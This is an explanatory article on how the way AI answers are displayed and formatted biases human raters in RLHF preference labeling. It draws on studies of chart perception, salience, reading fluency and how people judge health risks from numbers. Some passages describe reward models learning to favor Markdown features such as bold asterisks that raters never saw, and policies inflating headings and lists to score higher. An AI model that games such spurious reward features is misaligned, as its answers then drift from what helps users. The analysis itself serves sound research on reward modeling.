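# How the rendering and formatting of AI answers bias human raters, and what reward modeling pipelines should standardize

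## How a preference label is made and where presentation enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce the kinds of answers people prefer. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the work into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to users' questions. They then collect many human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages of training, and newer methods use tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Developers still rely heavily on RLHF for style and for qualities that nobody can easily write down as a rule.

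Some of the raters who compare the answers are paid annotators, and others are ordinary users who vote on a public site. Content affects their choices, but so do length, bold type, lists, layout, order and even loading time. The record of a choice doesn't show which of these influenced it.

### One label, from prompt to dataset

Suppose someone types "How do I soft-boil an egg?" This prompt goes to the language model being trained, which RLHF researchers call the policy. The policy generates its answer in tokens (words or pieces of words), usually choosing each with some randomness, so two runs on the same prompt give different answers. Public voting sites instead take the two answers from different models. Lambert writes that teams collecting answers for training want them from the current model or closely related models, because writing style differs between models.

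Here is one possible answer as a computer stores it:

```
Cook it for **6 minutes**:

1. Bring the water to a boil.
2. Lower the egg in with a spoon.
3. Cool it under **cold water** so that it stops cooking.
```

The asterisks are Markdown, a plain-text format for structured documents that John Gruber released in 2004. A program called a renderer turns the marks into visible formatting, and the rater sees something like this:

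> Cook it for **6 minutes**:
>
> 1. Bring the water to a boil.
> 2. Lower the egg in with a spoon.
> 3. Cool it under **cold water** so that it stops cooking.

Let the other answer give the same instructions in one plain paragraph.

The same stored table can appear as a grid in one application and as rows of vertical bars in another, because Markdown implementations differ. *CommonMark Spec* (MacFarlane, 2024) reports that dozens of implementations appeared in the decade after Markdown's release, and that some added tables and footnotes to the original syntax. The design of the rating screen also affects what raters see. In the interface that *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) describes, the question is at the top, the two answers appear below it in random left-right order, and raters scroll inside a panel when an answer is too tall for the display.

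The rater then reads both answers, skims them, or reads only one. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a public voting site for ten newly trained models and counted a vote only if the voter had time to read both answers. After this and other checks, 1,291 of 1,685 votes remained.

The rater then judges the two answers. Users of Scale AI's chat application pick "left preferred," "right preferred," "both good" or "both bad," according to the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025). Other teams ask for a grade on a five- or eight-step scale, though Lambert notes that developers have often reduced the grade to a win or loss before training. A win means only that one answer was preferred to the other, so an answer can win even if both recommend boiling the egg for half an hour.

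The choice may not express a lasting preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioral research to argue that people often construct a preference on the spot from cues in the situation. They think the problem matters most for judgments about values, which are their main concern. But a rater with no strong view about eggs also has to decide on some basis, and the look of the two answers is one available cue.

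The choice becomes a preference label, a record that the rater preferred one of two answers to the same prompt or judged them tied. For example, in a dataset of 140,000 conversations from LMArena (2025), which runs a large public voting site, each row holds one vote, with the winner, both conversations in full, and counts of tokens and Markdown elements. The key fields LMArena lists do not include the renderer, font or window size. The site launched a new interface on May 27, 2025, partway through the period the data cover.

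Even the text in a record can differ from the text the rater saw. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users vote on AI answers, and found that 11.2% of the conversations had continued after the vote. Before measuring anything, they cut each record back to what was visible at the time of the vote. Anyone who counts bold phrases over the whole stored conversation will, in those cases, attribute the vote to formatting that appeared after it.

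### From labels to scores, and from scores to a policy

A pile of wins and losses becomes useful for training once each answer has a score. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which relates two scores to the chance of a win:

P(A wins) = sigmoid(score A − score B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, the probability that A is preferred is one half. It approaches one as A's lead grows. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

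Researchers usually report the effect of formatting as a change in win odds, the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing. In the Bradley-Terry model, answer A's odds of beating answer B equal e^(score A − score B), so adding a fixed amount to A's score always multiplies its odds by the same factor. Zilinskas and colleagues found that win odds were 19% higher for each standard deviation by which one answer exceeded the other in bold text, after controlling for which models wrote the answers and for four other kinds of formatting. In an otherwise even contest, a 19% increase raises the odds from 1 to 1.19, which is a winning probability of 1.19 / 2.19, or about 54%.

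Public leaderboards use the formula to give each language model one score, while reward models use it to score individual answers, including ones that no rater has ever compared. Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. Training adjusts the model until the answers raters preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

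The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a single score, a simplification that leads to systematic errors on leaderboards. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicts. They use choice theory to explain this, arguing that people compare near-copies on the few details in which they differ. When two answers agree in content, formatting could well be one of those details.

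The last stage is training the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimization procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Any feature that raises the score therefore tends to become more common, whether or not the higher score is deserved. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which released human preference data, reports that a policy trained with its English reward model used substantially more headings, bold text and list items, and attributes the increase to a preference already present in that reward model.

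This kind of growth is not always a fault. Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the votes on models the agents had trained, then let the agents train further. In the first round of voting, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. After the further training, one model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the model's rating gap to a reference model shrank from 207 points to 35. The rating was adjusted for length and formatting, so the extra length probably does not account for the whole gain. The original 61 tokens, a few sentences, were probably also too short for many of the questions.

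### What the model writes and what the pipeline sets

How an answer looks depends on both the model and the pipeline. Answer formatting is the presentation the model produces: length, bold, headings, lists, emoji, tables and links. It is part of the stored text, and the policy can learn to change it. Display settings are the presentation set by the pipeline: the renderer, font, panel size, position of each answer and timing. These settings are not stored in the text, and the policy cannot directly control them.

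Most display settings apply to both answers, so they do not favor either one by themselves, but they change how much the formatting counts. If the Markdown is not rendered, the rater sees four asterisks around "6 minutes" in the egg answer instead of bold text that stands out. The rating page in *MDEval* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has a button that switches between the raw Markdown and the rendered view. This is convenient for inspection, but two raters may judge the same pair in different views.

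Position and timing can directly favor one answer. Random placement cancels the effect of position on average, but timing is harder to control because a slow model's answers arrive late. Scale AI found that users' preference rose with loading time. It suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough work, but allows that an unmeasured factor could be responsible. A reward model trained on those votes doesn't receive loading time as an input, so it can only fit the effect through text features that correlate with slowness or treat it as noise.

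Sometimes a decision about display changes the text itself. According to an OpenAI guide quoted in the forum post *FYI*, GPT-5 by default leaves Markdown out of answers it returns to developers' own programs, because some of those programs cannot render it. Two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, used Markdown inconsistently, which tended to lower their rankings when Scale AI showed their answers unaltered. Their scores rose once Scale AI adjusted for Markdown.

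The rater judges a rendered page, while the reward model usually receives the stored text. Where the rater sees "6 minutes" in bold, the reward model receives the same phrase with tokens for asterisks on either side. If bold answers win more often, the reward model learns to give higher scores to text with these asterisks, which the raters never saw.

That substitute works only while the display stays the same. *SteerRM* (2026) measures what a reward model has learned about formatting as the difference between its scores for the same content in Markdown and in plain text. That difference doesn't depend on how the answer is displayed, so if a developer puts the trained policy behind a voice assistant, the reward model will still score asterisks as it learned to from ratings of rendered pages.

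Little is known about how much the display matters. Lambert calls the design of rating interfaces "more of an art than a science" and says that the effect of subtle changes in them is not well studied. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) states that RLHF nonetheless assumes either that the interface makes no difference or that its designers have made it good enough to bring out stable preferences. *DxHF* (2025) did measure the effect of one interface, which breaks each answer into separate claims and links the similar ones. In a study with 160 participants, it raised the accuracy of the labels by 5% on average and added 18 seconds to each judgment.

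### When presentation is bias

Not every effect of presentation is a bias. Someone cooking can find "6 minutes" at a glance in the formatted answer but has to search for it in the paragraph. For that reader, the bold type is part of the answer's quality, and a rater who rewards it is doing the job properly. Chen and colleagues, citing earlier work on readability, argue more generally that visible structure makes text easier to read.

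Now suppose that the formatted answer gives the cooking time as "**2 minutes**" and the plain one gives six. Two minutes leaves the egg nearly raw, so a rater who picks the formatted answer because it looks more orderly has picked the worse answer. Presentation bias is the part of presentation's influence on the choice that does not come from helping a reader find, understand or check the content. It can also occur when both answers are correct, for instance when a rater is swayed by bold type on words that nobody needs to find. Whether formatting helps depends on the reader and the task, so counting Markdown elements cannot settle whether a given preference is biased.

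Formatting can correlate with winning for three reasons. First, better answers may contain more formatting, because a model with more to say writes longer answers and divides them into sections. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, give the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better. Second, formatting may help the rater understand the answer, and that understanding then decides the choice. Third, formatting may affect the choice without improving understanding, and only this third case is bias.

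Votes from a public site mix all three. Style control, which adds measured differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry regression, does not separate them either. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that controlling for length can remove a real signal of quality, since a longer answer may be more complete. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) has the same problem. It estimates what an AI judge would have preferred had both answers been equally long. To do this, it treats length as a mediator, a step between the model and the verdict, and sets the length difference to zero. This can remove the effect of whatever the judge valued in the additional material, as well as the effect of padding.

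When raters compare the same content in two formats, their preference can't come from one version having better content. In *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), two annotators compared 30 such pairs and preferred the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while four of five AI judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Sixty human judgments are too few to distinguish 57% from an even split. A larger test would give a more precise estimate, but it would still combine how much formatting helps raters with how much they like it for its own sake. Separating the two requires a second measurement, such as whether a rater who read a recipe can say afterwards how long to boil the egg.

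## What graphical perception experiments lead us to expect from raters

For decades, chart researchers have shown people the same data in different visual forms, asked them what values they see, and compared their replies with the true values. The forms that produce the smallest errors rank highest. Asking a reader how long an answer says to boil an egg applies the same method on a small scale.

Research on graphical perception, attention and ease of reading gives some grounds for predicting how raters will respond to bold text, headings, tables and charts. But the participants in these studies judged things like bars, snack foods and short sentences, never a pair of long AI answers. Every prediction about raters drawn from this work is therefore an inference, and some inferences are much weaker than others.

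### Reading values from charts

The classic experiments come from Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*. The two statisticians, who worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories, listed ten basic judgments that people make when they read numbers off a graph. They predicted this order, from most to least accurate:

1. position along a common scale
2. position along separate scales that do not line up
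3. length, direction and angle
4. area
5. volume and curvature
6. shading and color saturation

Part of their reasoning came from psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical quantities. If a is the actual size of something and p is its perceived size, then p = k × a^α, where k and α are constants. For length, α is close to 1, so a bar twice as long looks about twice as long. The exponent α is smaller for area and smaller still for volume. If α were 0.8, a circle with twice the area would look only about 1.7 times as big (2^0.8).

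Two experiments then tested the top of the order. In the first, 55 people looked at 50 bar charts, each with two marked bars or bar segments, and quickly estimated what percentage the smaller was of the larger. They could compare the positions of the tops when the marked pieces shared a baseline, but had to compare lengths when the pieces started at different heights. In the second experiment, 54 people judged the same numbers in bar charts and pie charts. Cleveland and McGill removed participants who had not followed the instructions, which left 51 in each experiment.

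The experiments measured error as log2(|judged percent − true percent| + 1/8), so each extra unit means roughly twice the error. Compared with judgments of position, errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large for length and about twice as large for the angles of a pie chart. Errors of about 16 percentage points or more were 5.3 times as frequent for length as for position, and 7.3 times as frequent for angle. The experiments did not find that people in technical jobs were more accurate than people without technical experience.

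*Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception* (Heer and Bostock, 2010) repeated the bar-chart experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Fifty people judged each chart, for five cents a judgment, on screens the researchers did not control. These conditions are closer to preference labeling than those of the original experiment. The five bar-chart judgments ranked in the same order as before, although length judgments were more accurate.

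Heer and Bostock also added pie charts and bubble charts to the same task. People judged angles at least as accurately as lengths, but they judged circular areas less accurately than either. In another experiment, with rectangles, people made the largest errors when both shapes were square. This is consistent with people comparing side lengths as a shortcut for comparing areas, which is most misleading when both shapes are squares.

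Suppose two AI answers present the same household budget, one as a pie chart and the other as a bar chart. Raters will probably misjudge the shares more often in the pie chart, and so more often miss a sentence that misstates them. This inference is fairly safe because raters do much the same task as participants in the experiments. But it predicts only misreading, and a rater can misread a pie chart and still prefer the answer that contains it.

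Cleveland and McGill agreed that tables would beat graphs if the only purpose were to convey exact numbers, but they saw the strength of graphs as letting people see patterns. Raters should therefore do better with a table when checking one figure and with a line chart when judging whether prices are rising. It also matters whether the numbers appear as percentages, frequencies or rows of icons. The accuracy ranking does not predict which kind of answer raters will choose when a question calls for both exact numbers and patterns.

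### Seeing which answer is longer

A rater can also see which of two answers is taller before reading either one. When the answers are side by side with their tops aligned, the rater can compare the positions of their bottom edges. When one answer is above the other, the rater has to compare two lengths in different places. If the chart results carry over, raters will judge differences in length more accurately in the side-by-side layout. *An experiment in graphical perception*, a later paper by Cleveland and McGill, adds that accuracy also depends on how far apart the compared objects are.

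Whether people notice a difference in size depends on how large it is relative to the objects being compared. According to Weber's law, d = k × x, where x is the size of one object and d is how much larger another must be for people to detect the difference with a given probability. If k were 0.1, people would detect the difference between 100 and 110 words with that probability, but a 1,000-word answer would have to be compared with one of 1,100 words. To capture what raters see, analysts should therefore probably compare lengths as a ratio rather than as a difference in words.

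Cleveland and McGill used the same law to explain why frames make bar lengths easier to compare. Two long bars of nearly equal length are hard to tell apart, but if each stands in a frame of the same size, the viewer can compare the small empty spaces instead. A rating panel can act as such a frame. If two answers fill 36 and 38 lines of a 40-line panel, their lengths differ by about 6%, but the shorter one has twice as much blank space below it. If both answers overflow the panel and scroll, their visible heights are equal and there is no blank space to compare.

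These experiments concern only whether people notice differences, and they don't imply that a rater who sees a taller answer will like it more. A rater who reads both answers in full will learn which is longer in any layout, so layout should matter most for raters who form an impression before they read.

### A shape that changes the judgment

A drawn shape can also mislead viewers even when the data is accurate. A bar chart of averages shows each average as the end of a bar, so the bar covers only one side of the average, although the underlying values lie on both sides. In 2012 the psychologists Newman and Scholl reported that viewers rated values inside the bar as more likely to belong to the data than values equally far from the average but outside it.

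This within-the-bar bias also appeared when the bars hung down from an upper axis, so a simple belief that low values are more common can't explain it. The bias can affect practical decisions. Okan and colleagues reported in 2018 that medical professionals misread accurate bar graphs of a patient's normal blood glucose and made improper adjustments as a result.

If an answer gives a clinic's average waiting time as 30 days and shows it as a bar, raters may picture most waits as shorter than 30 days. They may then doubt a correct statement in the other answer that many patients wait 40 days. This is a small extrapolation from the experiments, because raters make the same kind of judgment about the same kind of chart. It is also plausible that boxes and headings work in the same way, so that readers treat whatever appears under "Proven benefits" as a proven benefit, but the bar experiments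 are not evidence for this.

### Salience and the choice between options

Visual salience is how strongly something draws the eye because it differs from its surroundings. *When information security depends on font size* gives the example of a hundred arrows that all point left except one, which points right. Headings are salient in this sense, as is bold type in a plain paragraph.

*Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice* (Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues, 2011) tested whether visual salience changes what people choose. Seven hungry participants first ranked 15 snacks by preference. Each then made 1,050 choices between two snacks that flashed on a screen for 70 to 500 milliseconds. On every trial, the researchers made one snack stand out by dimming everything else to 65% brightness. Participants chose by looking toward the snack they wanted,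 and at the end they ate one of their choices, which gave them a reason to choose honestly.

At exposures below 200 milliseconds, brightness influenced the choice more than taste did. At longer exposures, taste mattered more. Brightness still had a detectable effect at 500 milliseconds, but it was smaller than the effect of a one-place difference in the ranking of 15 snacks.

Strength of preference mattered too. When participants had ranked the two snacks far apart, they picked the one they liked better more than 70% of the time from 300 milliseconds on, even if the other was brighter. When they had ranked the snacks close together, they picked the brighter one over the one they had ranked higher at least 40% of the time.

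In a second experiment, five participants also had to keep a running count while choosing. Preference now did not reach its full influence until 1,500 milliseconds, and brightness affected choices at every exposure. Brightness still had an effect when the same five people later chose by pressing a key instead of moving their eyes.

If these results apply to raters, bold text and headings should sway the choice most when the two answers are about equally good, and when the rater is hurried or distracted. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between near-identical models are unusually decisive, which fits the first prediction, although they did not trace those votes to formatting. Both predictions can be tested, since analysts can use many voting records to estimate how close two answers were in quality, and some records include how long the rater took.

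However, rating answers is very different from choosing a snack. A rater typically spends many seconds or minutes on a pair of answers, while the effect of brightness was already shrinking within half a second. A rater also has to read an answer piece by piece, while a snack is visible all at once. The extra brightness carried no information about the snack, but a bold phrase may be what the reader needs. The experiments are most relevant to raters who glance at two answers and pick one, so it would be useful to find out how many raters do that.

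*Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences* (2020) gives a sense of the likely size of the bias. In one online experiment, people chose the healthier of two foods 50% of the time when neither stood out, 53% when the healthier one did, and 47% when the other one did. Taste had a far larger effect. People chose the healthier food 71% of the time when they found it tastier and 29% when they did not. A shift of three percentage points hardly matters for any one choice, but if it always favored the same kind of formatting, a reward model trained on many thousands of labels could learn it.

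These effects may occur because people look longer at whatever stands out, and looking longer at something appealing makes them more likely to choose it. The review *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices* reports that the likelihood of choosing an item rises by 6% to 11% when people see it for 900 milliseconds instead of 300. That finding is about attractive options such as food and art, whereas an answer can contain mistakes, and bold type draws attention to those too. A rater who knows how to cook will spot a wrong cooking time in bold, such as "**2 minutes**", sooner than the same error in the middle of a paragraph. So bold type may help a wrong answer with raters who don't know the subject and hurt it with those who do.

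Salience also depends on contrast. Milosavljevic and colleagues explain that a very bright object stands out against dim surroundings, and a dark one against bright surroundings. Three bold phrases in a plain answer should therefore attract more attention than thirty in an answer that is half bold. Formatting should also matter more when only one of the two answers has it. Counting bold phrases would miss both effects.

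### Icons and emoji within the text

*Visual Embellishments are Potential Distractions in Double-Column Reading* (Hu, Stokes and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the rater's situation than snack photographs do, with text in two columns and small graphics in only one. Six participants with graduate-level education each read four passages while a camera tracked their eyes. One passage full of numbers had tiny charts within its sentences, and one passage of ordinary prose had a colored circle beside each mention of the word "roundabout." The other two passages had no graphics. After each passage, participants answered three comprehension questions and rated the experience.

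The researchers counted vertical eye movements and jumps between columns, since both can be signs of rereading. On average, these rose by only 0.16% and 0.13% in the passages with graphics. Three of the six readers made proportionally more vertical movements in those passages, and the other three made fewer. Comprehension scores did not detectably differ. All six read the passage with circles more slowly than the plain prose passage, and on average they rated it more distracting.

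The slower reading may have had little to do with the circles, because the two passages were about different subjects. Participants said they were much more familiar with smartphones in classrooms, the subject of the plain passage, than with roundabouts, the subject of the passage with circles. Because the texts differed and there were only six readers, the study can only suggest that the circles slowed reading. Hu and colleagues present it as exploratory and call for a larger experiment.

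Earlier studies give more specific grounds for a prediction about emoji. Cohn and colleagues (2018) found that people read a sentence more slowly when an emoji replaced one of its words, and that they also slowed down on the words that followed. Barach and colleagues (2021) found that when an emoji stood next to the word it illustrated, readers often skipped the word but took just as long to read the whole sentence.

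A rater who sees an emoji at the start of every list item will therefore probably look at it, and may skip a neighboring word. A rater may also glance from a plain answer to a decorated one beside it, though the evidence for this is weak. Neither effect determines which answer the rater prefers. The rater may enjoy the emoji or find them annoying, and some participants in another study that Hu and colleagues cite were annoyed by highlights and icons. The participants in these studies were also reading to understand a text, and a rater choosing the better of two texts may read differently.

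### Ease of reading and belief

Presentation could also affect whether raters believe an answer. Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes something in. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021) lists many influences on it, including the contrast between text and background, the font, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent. The theory is that people notice this ease without knowing where it comes from, and may take it as a sign that a statement is true. If so, a neatly laid-out answer would seem more accurate than a messy one with the same content.

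The best-known test of legibility is *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999). Reber and Schwarz asked 229 undergraduates to judge the truth of 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background in colors that were easy to read (blue and red) or harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). Participants judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easier ones significantly more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

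The effect may be even smaller, or absent. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies that tested a related claim, that legibility raises belief when an easy-to-read statement unexpectedly follows several hard-to-read ones. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the manipulation worked, but neither the contrast nor the unexpected change affected whether they judged a statement true. After combining their results with those of published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of color contrast may be less robust than researchers had thought.

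When an answer's table fails to render, the rater sees rows of vertical bars next to a tidy competitor. The fluency experiments support the prediction that the rater will read the broken table more slowly, but give only weak support for the prediction that the rater will find its contents less believable. The rater may still mark the answer down for being hard to use, whatever they believe about its contents. The original task was also very different, since participants judged single sentences about geography that many of them could only guess at. Raters are in a similar position when they cannot check an answer's claims, so any effect on belief is most likely to appear there.

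The evidence that repetition makes statements more believable is stronger than the evidence that legibility does. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that people rate statements as truer when they have encountered them before. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they estimated the difference at 0.37 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. Many AI answers state a conclusion at the top, explain it, and repeat it in a bold summary at the end. Raters could find such an answer somewhat more believable because of the repetition alone, and in the data this would look like an effect of length or bold type. This inference is loose, because participants in these studies typically encountered the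 statements in separate phases rather than within a single argument.

Even if easy text makes people too trusting, a team that made answers harder to read would probably pay for extra rating time without getting more careful labels. In a well-known experiment, people solved more trick mathematics problems when the font was hard to read. But in 2015, Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on the number of problems solved. The hard fonts only made people slightly slower. Solving a short puzzle is not the same as comparing two answers, but it requires the kind of careful thought that such a team would want.

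Pictures and charts might make a claim seem more authoritative even when they add no evidence. *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) describes how people judge claims true more often when an uninformative photo appears beside them, although the effect reverses for some statements. The evidence for charts is contradictory. Tal and Wansink reported in 2016 that people believed more strongly in a medication when its description included a simple graph that repeated information already in the text. They attributed this to the graph's scientific look.

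In 2018, Dragicevic and Jansen published four replications of the study with online participants. The version with the chart was no more persuasive than the text alone, and was sometimes less so. Their results suggested that the chart helped people understand how well the drug worked, though probably only a little. Raters who favor an answer with a chart may therefore have understood it better rather than been fooled by the chart, in which case their preference is not a bias. These experiments resemble the rater's task more closely than most graphical perception experiments do, because participants read a short text and judged what it claimed. But each participant saw only one version, while a rater sees the answers with and without the chart side by side, and may reward the chart simply as a sign of greater effort.

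## How the form of a number changes the judgment of a risk

Suppose someone asks how likely a medicine is to cause a blood clot. An AI could give the risk as 0.5%, 5 in 1,000 or 1 in 200, or it could draw 1,000 small figures and color five of them. The risk is the same in each case, but people do not always judge it to be the same size. A preference label on such answers may therefore depend on the form of a number as well as on whether the number is right.

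Most of the evidence comes from health communication, where researchers give patients or members of the public the same figure in different forms. The Making Numbers Meaningful series of systematic reviews covers 316 articles on health probabilities published through 2020. One paper in the series, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025), collects 466 findings on single probabilities and grades the evidence on each format from strong to insufficient, according to how credible and consistent the findings were.

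The reviewers distinguish several outcomes. Understanding is whether people can correctly find a number, compare it with another or calculate with it. Felt risk is how large or worrying a probability seems. Ancker and colleagues point out that felt risk has no right answer, so a format that raises it does not necessarily mislead anyone. Behavior is what people do or, more often in these studies, what they say they would do. Preference is which format people like, and the reviewers found mostly weak or contradictory evidence about it.

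### Percentages, frequencies and 1-in-X ratios

Changing a percentage to a frequency out of 100 or 1,000 seems to make little difference to how risky something feels. Ancker and colleagues describe five direct comparisons, none of which showed a significant difference in how large the probability seemed.

Which form people understand better depends on the task. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports strong evidence that people calculate the difference between two risks more easily from frequencies, such as 25 in 100 and 5 in 100, than from other formats. Yet in one large study it includes, people answered questions about differences better when a table gave percentages. In a trial with 245 participants, reported in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*, people understood summaries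 of medical research equally well with frequencies or percentages.

In 2011, Pighin and colleagues reported a series of experiments in which people generally judged a medical probability to be higher when it was written as 1 in X than as an equivalent frequency with a larger numerator. In one experiment, the gap narrowed when the researchers added an icon array, a grid of small figures or blocks in which color marks the people affected.

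Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. Sirota and colleagues found the effect in only two of five experiments in 2014, and in their paper's title they called it a "smaller-than-you-think phenomenon." Across the literature, Ancker and colleagues count 16 findings that show the effect and six that do not, and they rate the evidence as strong. This is good reason to believe the effect exists, but a count of findings doesn't measure its size. The direction of the effect may also depend on the probability. In an experiment described in *From numerical to empathy*, the 1-in-X form raised people's estimates of small probabilities and lowered their estimates of large ones.

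If one answer puts the risk of a clot at 1 in 200 and another puts the same risk at 5 in 1,000, a rater may find the first more alarming, or even conclude that the two disagree. It is hard to predict which answer the rater will choose, because an alarmed rater might value the warning or resent it.

AI answers can also describe risks in words. The European Commission's official terms for side effects define "common" as a chance between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Ancker and colleagues cite 12 findings that such terms make a risk seem larger or more worrying than the matching numbers do. But in 8 of 13 findings, people preferred numbers, with or without words, to words alone.

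Decimal places slightly affect how people judge a risk. In a study by Witteman and colleagues, extra digits made a risk seem higher, and people most trusted percentages with no more than one decimal place. An answer that gives a risk as 10.455% could therefore seem more frightening and less trustworthy than one that gives it as 10%.

### Overlooking the total

People often give too much weight to the first of the two numbers in a frequency, a tendency researchers call denominator neglect. Garcia-Retamero, Okan and Cokely (2012), in *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*, illustrate it with an experiment by Yamagishi. Participants rated death from cancer as more likely when they read that it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when they read that it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is nearly twice the first.

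Garcia-Retamero and Galesic tested whether pictures help people judge risks, using national samples of 513 people in the United States and 534 in Germany. Participants read about Estatin, an invented cholesterol drug that halved the risk of dying from a heart attack. The researchers varied the sizes of the groups with and without the drug. In one version, 5 of 100 people who took Estatin died, compared with 80 of 800 who did not. The death rates are 5% and 10%, but a reader who compares only the 5 and the 80 will think the drug is far more effective than it is. In another version, 40 of 800 treated people died and 10 of 100 untreated people did, so a reader who makes the same mistake will think a useful drug is harmful.

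Half of the participants also saw two icon arrays, with one circle for each patient and black circles for those who died. All participants then estimated how many of 1,000 patients would die with the drug and without it. The researchers counted the estimates as correct only if they implied a reduction of exactly 50%. They split participants into two groups by their scores on a short test of numeracy, the ability to work with numbers.

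| What participants saw | Wrong estimates, low numeracy | Wrong estimates, high numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal groups, numbers only | 56% | 6% |
| Unequal groups, numbers only | 74% | 26% |
| Unequal groups, numbers and icon arrays | 42% | 15% |

Most of the errors were in the direction that denominator neglect predicts. When the figures were 5 deaths in 100 and 80 in 800, 71% of the less numerate participants overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of the more numerate ones. Garcia-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer had found the same kind of overestimate in a 2010 study. Icon arrays reduced the errors most among people with low numeracy, although 42% of that group still got the answer wrong.

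In a similar study of 96 Polish immigrants in the United Kingdom, participants neglected denominators more when they read in English than in Polish, and icon arrays helped them more in English. Raters who work in a second language may have the same difficulty.

Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence on how denominators affect perceived risk as inconsistent, and several of the studies they cover found no denominator neglect. Most of those studies asked about the size of a single risk, which is easier than comparing two groups of different sizes. Emphasizing the denominator does not seem to help. In one experiment, putting it in bold red type made no difference to how large the risk seemed.

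Raters may mark down a correct answer because they misread its numbers. Suppose an answer accurately reports the Estatin trial, with 5 deaths in 100 patients and 80 in 800, and concludes that the drug halves the risk. A rater who compares 5 with 80 may think the arithmetic is wrong and choose a competing answer that exaggerates the benefit.

### Pictures that show only the people harmed

A picture can make denominator neglect worse if it leaves out the people who are not harmed. In 1997, Stone, Yates and Parker told participants that 30 of 5,000 users of a standard toothpaste would develop gum disease, compared with 15 of 5,000 users of an improved one. Participants offered to pay more for the improved toothpaste when they saw 30 and 15 stick figures than when they saw the numerals. Asterisks and bars had a similar effect.

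Stone, Sieck and colleagues (2003), in *Foreground:background salience*, suspected that the drawings worked because they showed only the people harmed (the foreground) and left the 5,000 people at risk (the background) as a number in the text. They tested this by drawing both. In the first experiment, 268 students learned that the standard toothpaste cost $2.29 and wrote down what they would pay for the improved one. They offered $3.60 on average when they saw asterisks, $3.39 when they saw numerals and $2.99 when they saw pie charts of all 5,000 people. The gap between asterisks and numerals could easily be due to chance, but the pie charts clearly lowered the offers.

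The pie slices were so thin that students may have misread them, so the second experiment, with 414 students, used bars with the figures printed on them. Students offered $3.94 when the bars showed only the people harmed, $3.23 when they saw numerals, and $3.12 when each bar also showed everyone at risk. The last two averages were too close to tell apart.

The students also rated the size of the risk reduction on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.45 with the harm-only bars, 3.90 with numerals and 3.27 with the full bars. These ratings followed the same pattern as the students' intended behavior, although the figures were the same in every version. Stone and colleagues attribute the difference to salience but acknowledge that they did not test that explanation directly.

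Later research supports the basic result. Ancker and colleagues find strong evidence that a risk seems larger in pictures of only the people affected than in pictures of the whole group. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people judge the difference between two risks, finds equally strong evidence that such pictures increase people's intention to act. *Probability Size Matters* (Okan, Stone and Parillo, 2020) reports that the effect shrinks as probabilities grow. This makes sense, because a picture of 60 people harmed out of 100 leaves out far fewer people than a picture of four.

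The pictures that most change people's judgment of a risk seem to differ from the ones they understand or like best. In one study, people found it easier to calculate a difference between risks from pictures that showed the whole group, and in another they preferred icon arrays that did so. Each result comes from a single study, but in this case a preference label might well favor the more informative picture.

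An icon array of the whole group can also make a risk seem smaller than the number alone does. *Icon arrays reduce concern over COVID-19 vaccine side effects* describes experiments on the US health authorities' announcement of a rare side effect of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. The announcement made people more averse to the vaccine unless they saw icon arrays of the tiny risk. However, Ancker and colleagues find strong evidence that adding such an array beside a frequency does not change how large the risk feels, so showing the number with the picture may limit the picture's effect.

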